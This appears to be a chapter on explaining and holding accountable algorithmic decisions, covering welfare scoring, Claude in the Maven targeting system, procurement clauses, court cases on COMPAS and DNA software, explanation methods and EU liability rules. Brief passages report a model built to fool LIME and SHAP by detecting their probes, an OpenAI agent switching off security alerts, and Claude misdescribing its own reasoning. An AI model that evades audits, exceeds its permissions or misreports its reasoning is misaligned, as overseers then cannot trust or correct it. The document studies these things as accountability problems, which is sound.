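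Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model to help staff decide which welfare applications to investigate. The city controlled the project itself, chose only 15 characteristics as inputs, and trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. When an early version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others, developers adjusted the training data until the gap shrank. In a pilot on real applications, the model was instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women, and it did no better than the city's staff at finding applications that needed investigation.

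Amsterdam dropped the Smart Check project. Its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists the city's assessments, including one on data protection, and gives September 2023 as the end date. Lighthouse Reports requested code and documents that year and says the city immediately disclosed everything and invited the journalists to a meeting. Lighthouse published its analysis in 2025 with *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*. According to the article republished by the Pulitzer Center, the analysis drew on several versions of the model and data on how it had scored real applicants.

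Because Amsterdam controlled the model, it could choose the inputs, change the training data, test the result on live cases, stop the project and publish its work without a supplier's permission. It still could not get better records. The city's files covered only what investigators had found about the people they investigated, and a model trained on such files may learn whom staff suspected as well as who broke the rules. Controlling the model also did not settle whether a city should score applicants for suspicion at all. The project still compares well with Rotterdam's, since Amsterdam discovered the failure in a pilot, while Rotterdam had used its model for four years.

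### Claude in the Maven system

The deployers in these cases lacked knowledge about a model, but a developer can also lack knowledge about how its customers use one. A serious example is Maven, a system that the software company Palantir supplies to the US military to help it find and select targets. In 2026 Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude, so Anthropic trained the language model, Palantir built the system around it, and the military decided what to strike.

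The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in that strike.

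The deaths and the military's use of Maven in the war are well established, but the cause of the strike is disputed. Press reports citing US officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Nobody has shown publicly whether Claude contributed to the choice of this target.

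Amodei's answer is plausible. A developer sees a customer's requests only if it runs the service or the customer shares the logs, and a military has strong reasons to keep targeting records from a supplier. Even complete knowledge of Claude's weights would not show what an officer asked, which files Palantir's software supplied or whether anyone checked the reply. The military would need to compare its own logs with the strike records to find out.

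Anthropic and the Pentagon had already quarrelled over what the military could do with Claude. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* says the dispute reportedly began when the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". The government then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. A supplier that limits use by contract but can't see the usage logs has to trust its customer to respect the limits.

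### What US and EU contract terms require

Public buyers can reduce these gaps through their contracts. In September 2026, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for federal agencies, issued a standard clause for AI contracts. The clause became mandatory on 19 October for the new contracts it covers. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that the clause works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. It follows December 2025 guidance in which the White House budget office told agencies to demand more documentation from AI suppliers.

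The EU's counterpart is a set of model contractual clauses, which procurement specialists drafted with the European Commission's support and updated in March 2025. They grew out of purchasing terms that Amsterdam wrote in 2018. The table compares the GSA clause with the EU version for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who receives welfare.

| Term | GSA clause | EU model clauses |
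|---|---|---|
| Status | Mandatory for GSA contracts it covers | Voluntary template |
| Systems covered | Language models, and products that depend on them, if they handle government data | High-risk systems of any kind |
| Testing | The agency may run its own automated tests on the deployed system | The buyer may audit whether the supplier complies |
| Logs | A summary of the system's steps, sources and choice of model, if it records them | The system must record events automatically |
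| Changes | Notice within seven days of finding a harmful change | The supplier must keep the system compliant throughout the contract |
| End of contract | The contractor deletes government data and fine-tuned weights, unless told otherwise | The supplier hands over the buyer's datasets |

The GSA clause is stricter where it applies, but it would not cover the Epic model or either Dutch one, because none of them is a language model. The EU clauses would suit all three cases, though a buyer with little bargaining power may be unable to get a vendor to sign them.

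The GSA's AI contract clause lets an agency test a system as its staff use it, with the system's filters and instructions in place. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that a demonstration on a separate copy would not show how the real service behaves. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

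The public learns nothing from a test if the buyer has to keep the results secret. Contracts for hospital software used to contain gag clauses of this kind. Rules under the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 US law, now stop makers of certified health-record software from silencing customers about its safety and usability. Buyers of other systems have to negotiate the right to publish. The EU clauses help a little, because they require the supplier to help with an entry in a public register like the one that lists Smart Check.

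In the United States, the right to test could be used for political ends. The GSA clause lets an agency suspend a model at any time and allows assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that people could understand that last phrase in very different ways. An official could use it to punish a vendor for answers the government dislikes. Publishing the tests and their results would make such punishment harder to hide.

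For systems that act in several steps, the contractor must supply logs with a summary of the steps, the sources consulted, the model that handled the request and the human reviewers who had access. The clause states that this is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". That limit is sensible, since Claude described a method of addition it had not used. Even so, records like these would show whether anyone consulted the model at all, which is the main open question about Minab.

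The contractor must notify the agency within seven days of identifying a change that weakens safeguards or makes outputs worse or more biased. The agency may therefore have used the worse model for months before it is notified, and may never find out if the contractor doesn't check for a decline. When a contractor replaces a model, it must make "reasonable efforts" to let the agency use the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days if the new version is a major one, or 15 days if it is minor.

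Whether that is long enough depends on how soon the buyer learns the right answers. In the 2021 study, Michigan had about eight sepsis cases a day, or 240 in 30 days. If a model catches about a third of them, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is

1.96 × √(0.33 × 0.67 / 240) ≈ 6 percentage points

With only 15 days, it would be about 8 points. A welfare office whose investigations take months would have no results from new cases by then. It would have to run old cases through the new model, which it can do only if it has kept the files and prepared the test.

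Many contractors don't control the timetable either, because they build on another company's model. The clause then requires them only to pass on the developer's notice within five business days and do their best to arrange access to the successor. Zava gives the example of Anthropic, which announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. OpenAI scheduled its tool for running such tests to close on the same day, so a buyer that relied on it would have had to rebuild its tests as well.

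Under the GSA clause, the contractor must delete fine-tuned weights and all copies when the contract ends and document the deletion. This stops the vendor from reusing what the model learned from government files, but it also destroys evidence. If someone challenges a decision a year later, as teachers and defendants have challenged vendors' scores, nobody may be able to run the model that produced it. The agency can prevent this by ordering the contractor in writing to keep or hand over a copy, along with access to the base model. The EU clauses cover rights in datasets and leave ownership of the model to the main contract.

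Ending a contract also costs money. If an agency does so because the contractor broke its terms, the contractor is liable for the cost of removing the system only up to 25 per cent of the value of the order. The agency pays any cost above that, which gives it a reason to put up with a poor model. The order to abandon Anthropic's products showed that a government may also have to switch suppliers for reasons unrelated to performance.

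### Vendors' objections

Vendors object to the cost of such terms. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, asked GSA to phase the clause in and warned that compliance could burden some firms more than others. Running an old model beside its successor takes computing power, and a small firm has fewer customers to share the cost of documentation. If the terms drive small firms away, agencies will depend even more on a few large vendors. Palantir called on GSA to withdraw the rule.

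Contractors also say they can't disclose information they don't have. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argue that a firm that resells or builds on someone else's model can't force the developer to provide information. Nvidia, which publishes models of its own, wrote that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA largely accepted this argument, and the final clause binds subcontractors only if they handle government data. A company that only published the weights has no obligations to the agency, so the agency may learn no more about how the model was trained than the public does.

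GSA also made a concession on confidentiality. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June draft expressly freed contractors from disclosing source code, weights or trade secrets. An agency might want these to trace a fault to its cause, but it would seldom need them to check whether the model works on the people it serves, which is the first concern for most public buyers. The Michigan researchers checked this with Epic's scores and the hospital's own records. To explain the result, they needed to know how Epic had defined sepsis and which inputs the model used. A vendor can share that much without giving a rival the means to copy its product.

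## The explanation owed to a person judged by a model

The Michigan researchers could explain the sepsis model's results because they had thousands of patients' records. A person who gets a refusal, a bad rating or a prison sentence has only their own case, and often knows little more than the outcome. The information they need depends on what they want to dispute, and people use the word "explanation" for at least four different things.

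### Four kinds of explanation

The full algorithm is the trained model and the code that runs it. The factors are the facts about the person that affected the result, and ideally how much each one counted. A counterfactual describes what would have changed the result. A justification gives the reason for having the rule. The table shows all four for an applicant whom the lender's model refuses because the lender's records put their income at 20 thousand.

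| Explanation | What the lender would disclose | What the applicant could dispute with it |
|---|---|---|
| Full algorithm | The program and its threshold of 25 | Whether the software followed the rule |
| Factors | Only income counted, and the record shows 20 | Whether the record is right |
| Counterfactual | An income above 25 would have been enough | Whether an error in the record mattered |
| Justification | Neither of the two past borrowers who earned less than 25 repaid | Whether the rule is fair or well founded |

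If the applicant really earns 30, the factors reveal the mistake and the counterfactual shows that correcting it would reverse the decision. The lender can provide both without publishing its model. If the applicant suspects a software fault, someone has to repeat the calculation using the full algorithm and the data. An expert who promises to keep both secret can do this.

An applicant who really does earn 20 has no error to correct and needs the justification. It would show them that the rule was based on two borrowers, which the full algorithm would not, and they could fairly object that two are too few to support any rule.

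Most people don't know at first whether anything went wrong. They therefore need at least the factors behind a decision and a counterfactual to decide whether to contest it, and on what grounds.

### Eric Loomis's sentence

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a program by the company Northpointe that estimates how likely people with a similar history are to commit another crime. Loomis scored high-risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

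Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the factors. Loomis had a constitutional right to be sentenced on accurate information, and he argued that the secrecy kept him from checking whether he had been. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected his appeal in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The justices reasoned that he had seen the same scores as the sentencing judge and could check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with them, including one that gave him 12 earlier arrests. The sentencing judge had also said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

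The court did bar judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. Each report must include a warning that Northpointe keeps its weighting secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population. It must also cite studies that question whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.

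Loomis could see the answers that went into his score, but not how much each one counted. *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), by the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, describes a New York prisoner, Glenn Rodríguez, who had the same problem. After a parole board turned him down, he found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form, but he could not show that it had changed his score because the weighting was secret.

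The justices knew little more than Loomis did. The two sides could not agree whether COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor or only compared men with other men. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and that "few answers were available". Yet the court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief. The required warnings tell judges that a score may be unreliable, but a judge who doesn't know how COMPAS works can't tell how much to discount the score.

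### Houston's teachers

From 2011 to 2015 Houston's school district rated many of its teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical model from the software company SAS. The model compares the progress of a teacher's students on standardised tests with the average across Texas. The system then divides the result by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, to get a rating. If the standard error is 2, a result of −4.02 gives −2.01, which counts as "well below" expectations, while a result of −3.98 gives −1.99, which counts as "below". The district aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

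The teachers' union and several teachers sued the Houston school district. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that teachers had no way to check the scores SAS's software gave them. SAS kept the software secret, and the district did not audit the results. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores, even with far more access to the code than a teacher would get. Each teacher's score also depended on the other teachers' scores. The district told teachers that it could not correct one score without paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change other teachers' ratings.

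Smith relied on an earlier appeals court ruling that two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests should have had the chance to have their urine samples tested again. He decided that the same principle applied to the teachers, and rejected the district's request to dismiss their claim before trial. He did not order SAS to reveal anything. He wrote that when a public body bases high-stakes decisions on a secret algorithm that people can't fairly challenge, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

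The teachers lost their separate argument that EVAAS was a bad measure of teaching. The US Constitution requires only a rational connection between a public policy and its goal, and one of the teachers' experts had accepted that the scores correlate with effectiveness. Smith's reasoning therefore supports a right to check the calculation, but does little for teachers who object to the justification for using the scores.

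The district settled in October 2017, so the due process claim never went to trial. According to the union's announcement, which Ravitch reposted in *Good news VAM is dead in Houston* (2017), the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they can't independently test or challenge. The national union, AFT, says the district also had to pay $237,000 in legal costs.

### The DNA software in Corey Pickett's case

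Corey Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code itself. Police had arrested him in Jersey City in 2017 after a shooting that killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl. Traditional methods could not interpret the DNA traces on the guns, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose program, TrueAllele, linked Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask. TrueAllele calculates how much more probable the data would be if a particular person had left some of the DNA than if an unrelated person had.

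The trial judge held a hearing on whether the method was reliable enough to use as evidence, and a co-founder of Cybergenetics testified for the prosecution. The defence asked to have its own expert examine the code before questioning him, but the judge refused.

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), three judges of the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, reversed that decision. They ordered access to the code and the records of its development under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. A defendant must first show a particular need for access. Judges must consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the company's property, and anything else unusual about the case. The court wrote that intellectual property law exists to stop competitors from stealing secrets and was never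 meant to hide relevant information from a defendant.

The court pointed out that earlier reviews had found faults. Experts had found significant errors in the code of a breathalyser used in New Jersey, and New York City had to drop its own DNA program after a review in 2017. The judges also mentioned errors in a rival program, STRmix. Its makers replied in STRmix (2021) that several briefs in the case contained incorrect information about it. Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021) reports that the prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on incorrect information.

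The ruling gives defendants much more than Loomis or the Houston teachers got, but it helps more with some programs than with others. People wrote TrueAllele's code to carry out a stated mathematical method, so an expert can compare the two. For a trained model, an expert would also need the weights, permission to run the model, and probably the training data.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

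An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a contract costing 10 euros a month to a woman whom the court papers call CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, which found that she was not creditworthy. When CK asked for the reasons, the agency gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good, and said it had weighted certain data about her equally.

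An Austrian court held in 2019 that the agency owed CK a proper explanation, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK sued again. The court that heard this case appointed an expert, who recommended giving her the data used, the formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges behind those values. The expert also wanted the agency to hand over other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

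The court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Its purpose is to let the person give their view and contest the decision, and few people could do that with a formula. The judges added that a company must explain the result even if its system is complicated.

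They suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. This kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, can be useful even when the person can't easily change the data. If the agency told CK that she would have passed at another address, she would know that her address had counted against her and could object to that, even if she couldn't easily move house to get a phone contract.

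The agency had also claimed that its method was a trade secret. The Luxembourg court ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would expose a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see. The judges also ruled that an Austrian law was incompatible with EU law because it generally refused access whenever a trade secret would be endangered, which decided the outcome in advance.

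This is a better solution than Wisconsin's because a body other than the company can inspect the method. CK may still have to trust that body. She had good reason to want to check for herself, because the agency's first account contradicted its own decision.

### European rights to an explanation

CK's rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. A company can still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

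These rights depend heavily on whether the decision is fully automated. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to accept or reject a customer, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. Otherwise the credit agency could say that it hadn't made the decision, and the lender could say that it didn't know anything about the score. But if a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence, Article 22 probably doesn't apply.

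Article 86 of the EU's AI Act will cover some of those cases. It lets a person ask the deployer to explain an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, even if an employee made it. The decision must affect the person significantly, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only to systems on the Act's high-risk list, which includes those used for credit scoring and hiring, and only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right.

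The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The right to an explanation in Article 86 concerns the listed uses and depends on the same classification, so people can probably rely on it only from 2 December 2027.

### Lawsuits over hiring scores

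The United States has no general right to such an explanation. Lenders there must give the specific main reasons for refusing credit, and may not simply say that the applicant's score was too low. Employers have no equivalent duty, so rejected job applicants have tried to use other laws.

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He claims that its algorithm discriminated against him on all three grounds (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He also alleges that the software kept him from more than 100 jobs before any employer could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). Workday denies discriminating. In 2025 a federal judge let the age claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants over 40. In June 2026 Workday failed to get claims under California law dismissed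 (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

These rulings allow the case to continue but do not decide whether the software discriminated. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence that an applicant could not get by asking. Mobley had to sue on the basis of a pattern of rejections because he had no explanation for any of them.

*Kistler v. Eightfold AI* concerns explanations more directly. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, describes the case as a test of whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on background and credit reports, covers AI scores for job applicants. If it does, applicants could see what the scoring company holds about them and dispute mistakes, and an employer would have to show them the report before rejecting them because of it. Applicants would learn the factors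 behind their scores, though perhaps not how much each one counted. Both lawsuits were undecided when Mills wrote in October 2026.

### Whether the explanation is true of the model

The Luxembourg judges required an explanation of what the company "actually applied". This explanation is easy to give for the lender's threshold but difficult for a complex model, whose developer may not be able to trace how it reached a result. Companies therefore often produce an explanation afterwards, using a second program that varies the model's inputs and records how the output changes.

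Suppose the lender adopts a model with two inputs. It predicts a 20 per cent chance of repayment for applicants who earn less than 25 thousand and have moved within the past year, and an 80 per cent chance for everyone else. An applicant in the first group asks why they were given 20 per cent.

SHAP, a popular method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), divides the 60-point drop between the factors. It starts from a typical applicant (here, one with neither problem), adds the factors one at a time in every possible order, and averages each factor's effect.

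| Order | Effect of low income | Effect of recent move |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then move | 0 | −60 |
| Move first, then income | −60 | 0 |
| Average | −30 | −30 |

The applicant learns that each factor accounted for 30 points of the loss. The arithmetic is right, but most people would conclude that correcting one factor would recover half the loss. In this model, correcting either one restores the full 80 per cent. If the lender had wrongly recorded a move, the applicant might decide the mistake was not worth contesting, although it was the whole reason for the refusal.

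Another method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the application, has the model score them, and fits a simple formula to the results. If it gave equal importance to the four possible combinations in this example, the best formula would be

score = 95 − 30 (if income is low) − 30 (if the applicant moved)

This formula gives the refused applicant 35 instead of 20 and is also wrong by 15 points for each of the other three combinations. How closely such a formula matches the model is called its fidelity. A company can measure fidelity, but a person who receives only the explanation can't.

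A developer can also deliberately design a model so that its explanations mislead. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), by Dylan Slack and colleagues, describes a model that judged real people by race alone but switched to a harmless factor whenever it received the kind of artificial input that these two explanation methods create. The explanations then often pointed to the harmless factor. This worked better against LIME than against SHAP.

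Even an honest developer can give a misleading explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly affected a model's output. When they replaced the model's trained weights with random numbers, some methods highlighted almost the same parts as before, so those highlights can't have shown much about what the model had learned. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that for many kinds of model, SHAP and similar methods can be no better than guessing at predicting how changing one factor would change the output.

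A counterfactual is easier to verify, because a regulator can enter the changed facts and see whether the result changes. But the lender could still be selective, truthfully telling the applicant that a higher income would have been enough and never mentioning the move. A regulator could guard against this by requiring the company to list every single change that would have reversed the decision, at least for models with few inputs.

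### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks companies should not need after-the-fact explanations of models for serious decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly could replace it. If an explanation matches the model for 90 per cent of people, it is wrong for the other 10 per cent, and the people who receive it don't know which group they are in.

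COMPAS illustrates her point. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica fitted a formula to its scores and concluded that they depended on race, after allowing for age and criminal record. Rudin and two colleagues later argued that the formula had misjudged how the scores vary with age, and that correcting this weakened the apparent dependence on race. Neither side can prove its account because Northpointe keeps the workings of COMPAS secret.

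Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate when the data consists of meaningful facts, such as age and previous arrests. Her example is a model that predicts a new arrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three previous offences. It was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida. Abrahamson's opinion for the Supreme Court of Wisconsin had already cited a similar finding from a 2014 study, in which four facts about a prisoner performed just as well as COMPAS. Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if a readable model performs equally well.

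Some critics reply that this condition often fails. No readable model comes close to a modern language model at working with text, and the researchers who chose readable rules for pneumonia patients had to accept slightly lower accuracy. Rudin's proposal would still allow black boxes in such cases, but the company would have to try a readable model first and report the difference in accuracy, which seems a reasonable burden when someone's freedom or job is at stake. A company that publishes a three-line rule also loses exclusive use of it, because a competitor can copy it in a minute.

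Readable models don't always improve human judgement either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments with about 3,800 people who used models to estimate apartment prices. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This is a bigger concern for officials who use such models than for the person they judge, who has only one decision to check and a strong reason to check it carefully.

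A readable rule can still be a bad one. A man of 19 can see why the rule in Rudin's example puts him in the high-risk group, and he can check that the court has his age right. He may still object that he can't change his age or sex, and that the prediction is based mostly on what other young men did. The Wisconsin justices accepted the use of gender in COMPAS because they thought it made the scores more accurate. A man who knows the rule can at least ask whether accuracy is enough to justify it.

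## Accountability when nobody fully understands the model

The young man can ask whether accuracy justifies the rule, but his question achieves little unless somebody has to answer it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, a regulator or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify what it did. The forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may face consequences.

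The consequences need not be legal penalties. Bad publicity can end an official's career, and an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone can report to a parliament that can. But Bovens insists that some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. By this standard, Anthropic was only weakly accountable to the British committee chair who asked for METR's unredacted assessment. The company replied and gave reasons, but it decided for itself what to hand over.

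A company can therefore be transparent without being accountable. X has published the value it gives to a user's report of a post, but no forum can make the company explain why that value is −234. Diakopoulos (2026) similarly argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits produce information that a forum still has to understand and use.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. A company can settle a lawsuit without explaining its conduct, and a minister who resigns over a failure may owe no compensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and so consider only who must pay.

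The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). So many people contribute to a computer system that none of them seems responsible for it. Programmers treat bugs as inevitable, and people blame the computer. The last barrier is what she called "ownership without liability". Software companies claimed strong property rights in their programs, but their licences disclaimed responsibility for what the programs did. A developer that owns a model's weights and disclaims all responsibility for its answers is in the same position.

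### The argument that nobody can answer for a model

Large models seem to add a barrier that Nissenbaum's list does not include. The argument runs as follows:

1. People can answer only for what they can explain.
2. Nobody can fully explain what a large model has learned.
3. So nobody can answer for what a large model does.

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that the makers of machines that learn can't always predict or control what those machines will do, so it would be unfair to blame the makers for the results.

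Nobody can fully explain a large model, but a body holding its developer to account seldom needs a full explanation. After an OpenAI agent switched off security alerts, the company could identify the instruction the agent had misread. It could also say what tests it had run, whether it had seen similar behaviour before and why the agent had permission to change the alerts. A regulator could judge OpenAI's precautions from those answers without knowing which weights were involved.

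Society already holds organisations responsible for behaviour whose mechanism they don't know. Employers, for example, answer for accidents that their drivers cause at work, though nobody can trace a driver's mistake through the brain. This weakens the claim that people can answer only for what they can explain. The comparison with AI models is imperfect, because people have long experience of how drivers fail and can question a driver afterwards.

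The argument also uses "explain" in two senses. Explaining a model means tracing how its weights produce an output, while explaining conduct, which is what Bovens requires, means giving reasons for a decision. People at a company decided to train the model, release it, connect it to email accounts or medical records, and keep it running after complaints. They can give reasons for those decisions even if they can't explain the model.

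These reasons are worth less if the company doesn't know what its product will do. That makes its task harder, but the company still has to justify releasing the model, for instance by showing that it tested the model under realistic conditions or kept it away from tasks where a mistake would be serious. If it can't, the forum can conclude that it should not have released the model.

Outsiders can hold a developer accountable only if they know who made the decision. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how developers should assign responsibility. The code is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who follow it assign four responsibilities for the most serious risks: overseeing how the company handles the risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring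 that work, and checking that it is adequate. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. This makes it harder for a company to claim later that nobody was responsible for the decision.

Matthias's view fits some cases. A company might test a model thoroughly, restrict its use and still cause harm in a way that no available test could have revealed. It would be unfair to blame anyone at the company. But unless the company compensates the victim, the victim is left to bear the loss.

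### Liability without understanding

Strict liability makes a company pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution, without anyone having to explain the model. The usual worry is that this punishes companies without preventing further harm. A company that doesn't know why its model failed can't correct the cause, so it may pay, raise its prices and fail again.

The economist Steven Shavell gave the main reply in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A company that must pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to do less of a risky activity, as well as to take more care. Suppose an AI agent earns its vendor 2 euros per task, and one task in 10,000 causes 50,000 euros of damage. Over 10,000 tasks, the vendor would earn 20,000 euros and owe 50,000, a loss of 30,000.

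Now suppose the vendor finds from its records that four-fifths of the damage comes from the tenth of tasks in which the agent may delete files. If it stops offering those tasks, it earns 18,000 euros on the other 9,000 tasks and expects to owe 10,000 for damage, a gain of 8,000. The vendor can prevent most of the harm by identifying the tasks that cause it, even if it doesn't know why the agent fails at them.

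Liability works less well when victims can't tell that a model harmed them, or when the damage is more than the company could pay. A firm worth 100 million euros has little more to lose from a disaster costing 10 billion than from one costing 100 million. For very large risks, a regulator therefore has to act before the harm occurs. Liability may also discourage useful products if their makers must pay for every failure while other people enjoy most of the benefits.

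### A claim under the EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, will apply strict liability to software, including AI systems, that companies first put on the EU market from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantial update can count as a new product.

A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. The victim normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be almost impossible if it meant explaining a neural network. The directive addresses this with duties to disclose evidence and with presumptions, which are facts that a court accepts unless the company disproves them.

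Suppose a company releases an app in January 2027 that suggests insulin doses to people with diabetes. A user injects a suggested dose, faints from low blood sugar and breaks her wrist. Treatment and lost wages cost her 9,000 euros. The table shows how her claim could proceed.

| Stage | What the user must do | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Getting evidence | Show that the claim is plausible, for instance with the app's message and a hospital record | Ask the court to keep trade secrets confidential |
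| Proving a defect | Show that a defect is likely, if the technology makes full proof too difficult | Show that the app was as safe as people could expect |
| Proving the cause | Show that the defect is a likely cause of the injury, under the same condition | Show that something else caused it |
| Answering a defence | Dispute the company's evidence | Prove that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time |

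Once the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose its test results, complaints and records of updates, and to present them in a form that is easy to understand. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the app was defective. The same presumption applies if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, such as a legal duty to keep logs. (The AI Act's own logging duty for high-risk systems has not started, because of the postponement to December 2027 or later.)

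Suppose the company complies. Its records show that low blood sugar put 2 in every 1,000 users in hospital each year with the previous version of the app, and 6 in every 1,000 with this one. If the two groups of users are otherwise alike, the probability that the new version caused a particular user's injury is

(6 − 2) / 6 ≈ 67 per cent

Courts in many European countries normally require a high degree of probability, so a claimant who shows a 67 per cent probability that a product was defective or caused the harm might lose. Under the directive, a court can accept that a defect or cause is merely likely when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. No figure defines "likely", but a 67 per cent probability should give the claimant a reasonable chance of success. According to the recitals, which state the reasons for the rules, a claimant need not explain an AI system's characteristics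 or how they make the case harder to prove.

The company could still win, for example by rerunning the user's logged inputs and showing that the app had suggested a safe dose, or that she injected more than it suggested. If she mistyped an input, the claim would not necessarily fail, because a product must also be reasonably safe when people make foreseeable mistakes.

One of the company's defences is that scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This defence depends on what the most advanced accessible knowledge would have revealed, so a company cannot benefit from failing to investigate. It also should not be enough to say that nobody can explain the model, because the defect is an unsafe dose, and tests can find unsafe doses whether or not anyone knows how the model calculates them.

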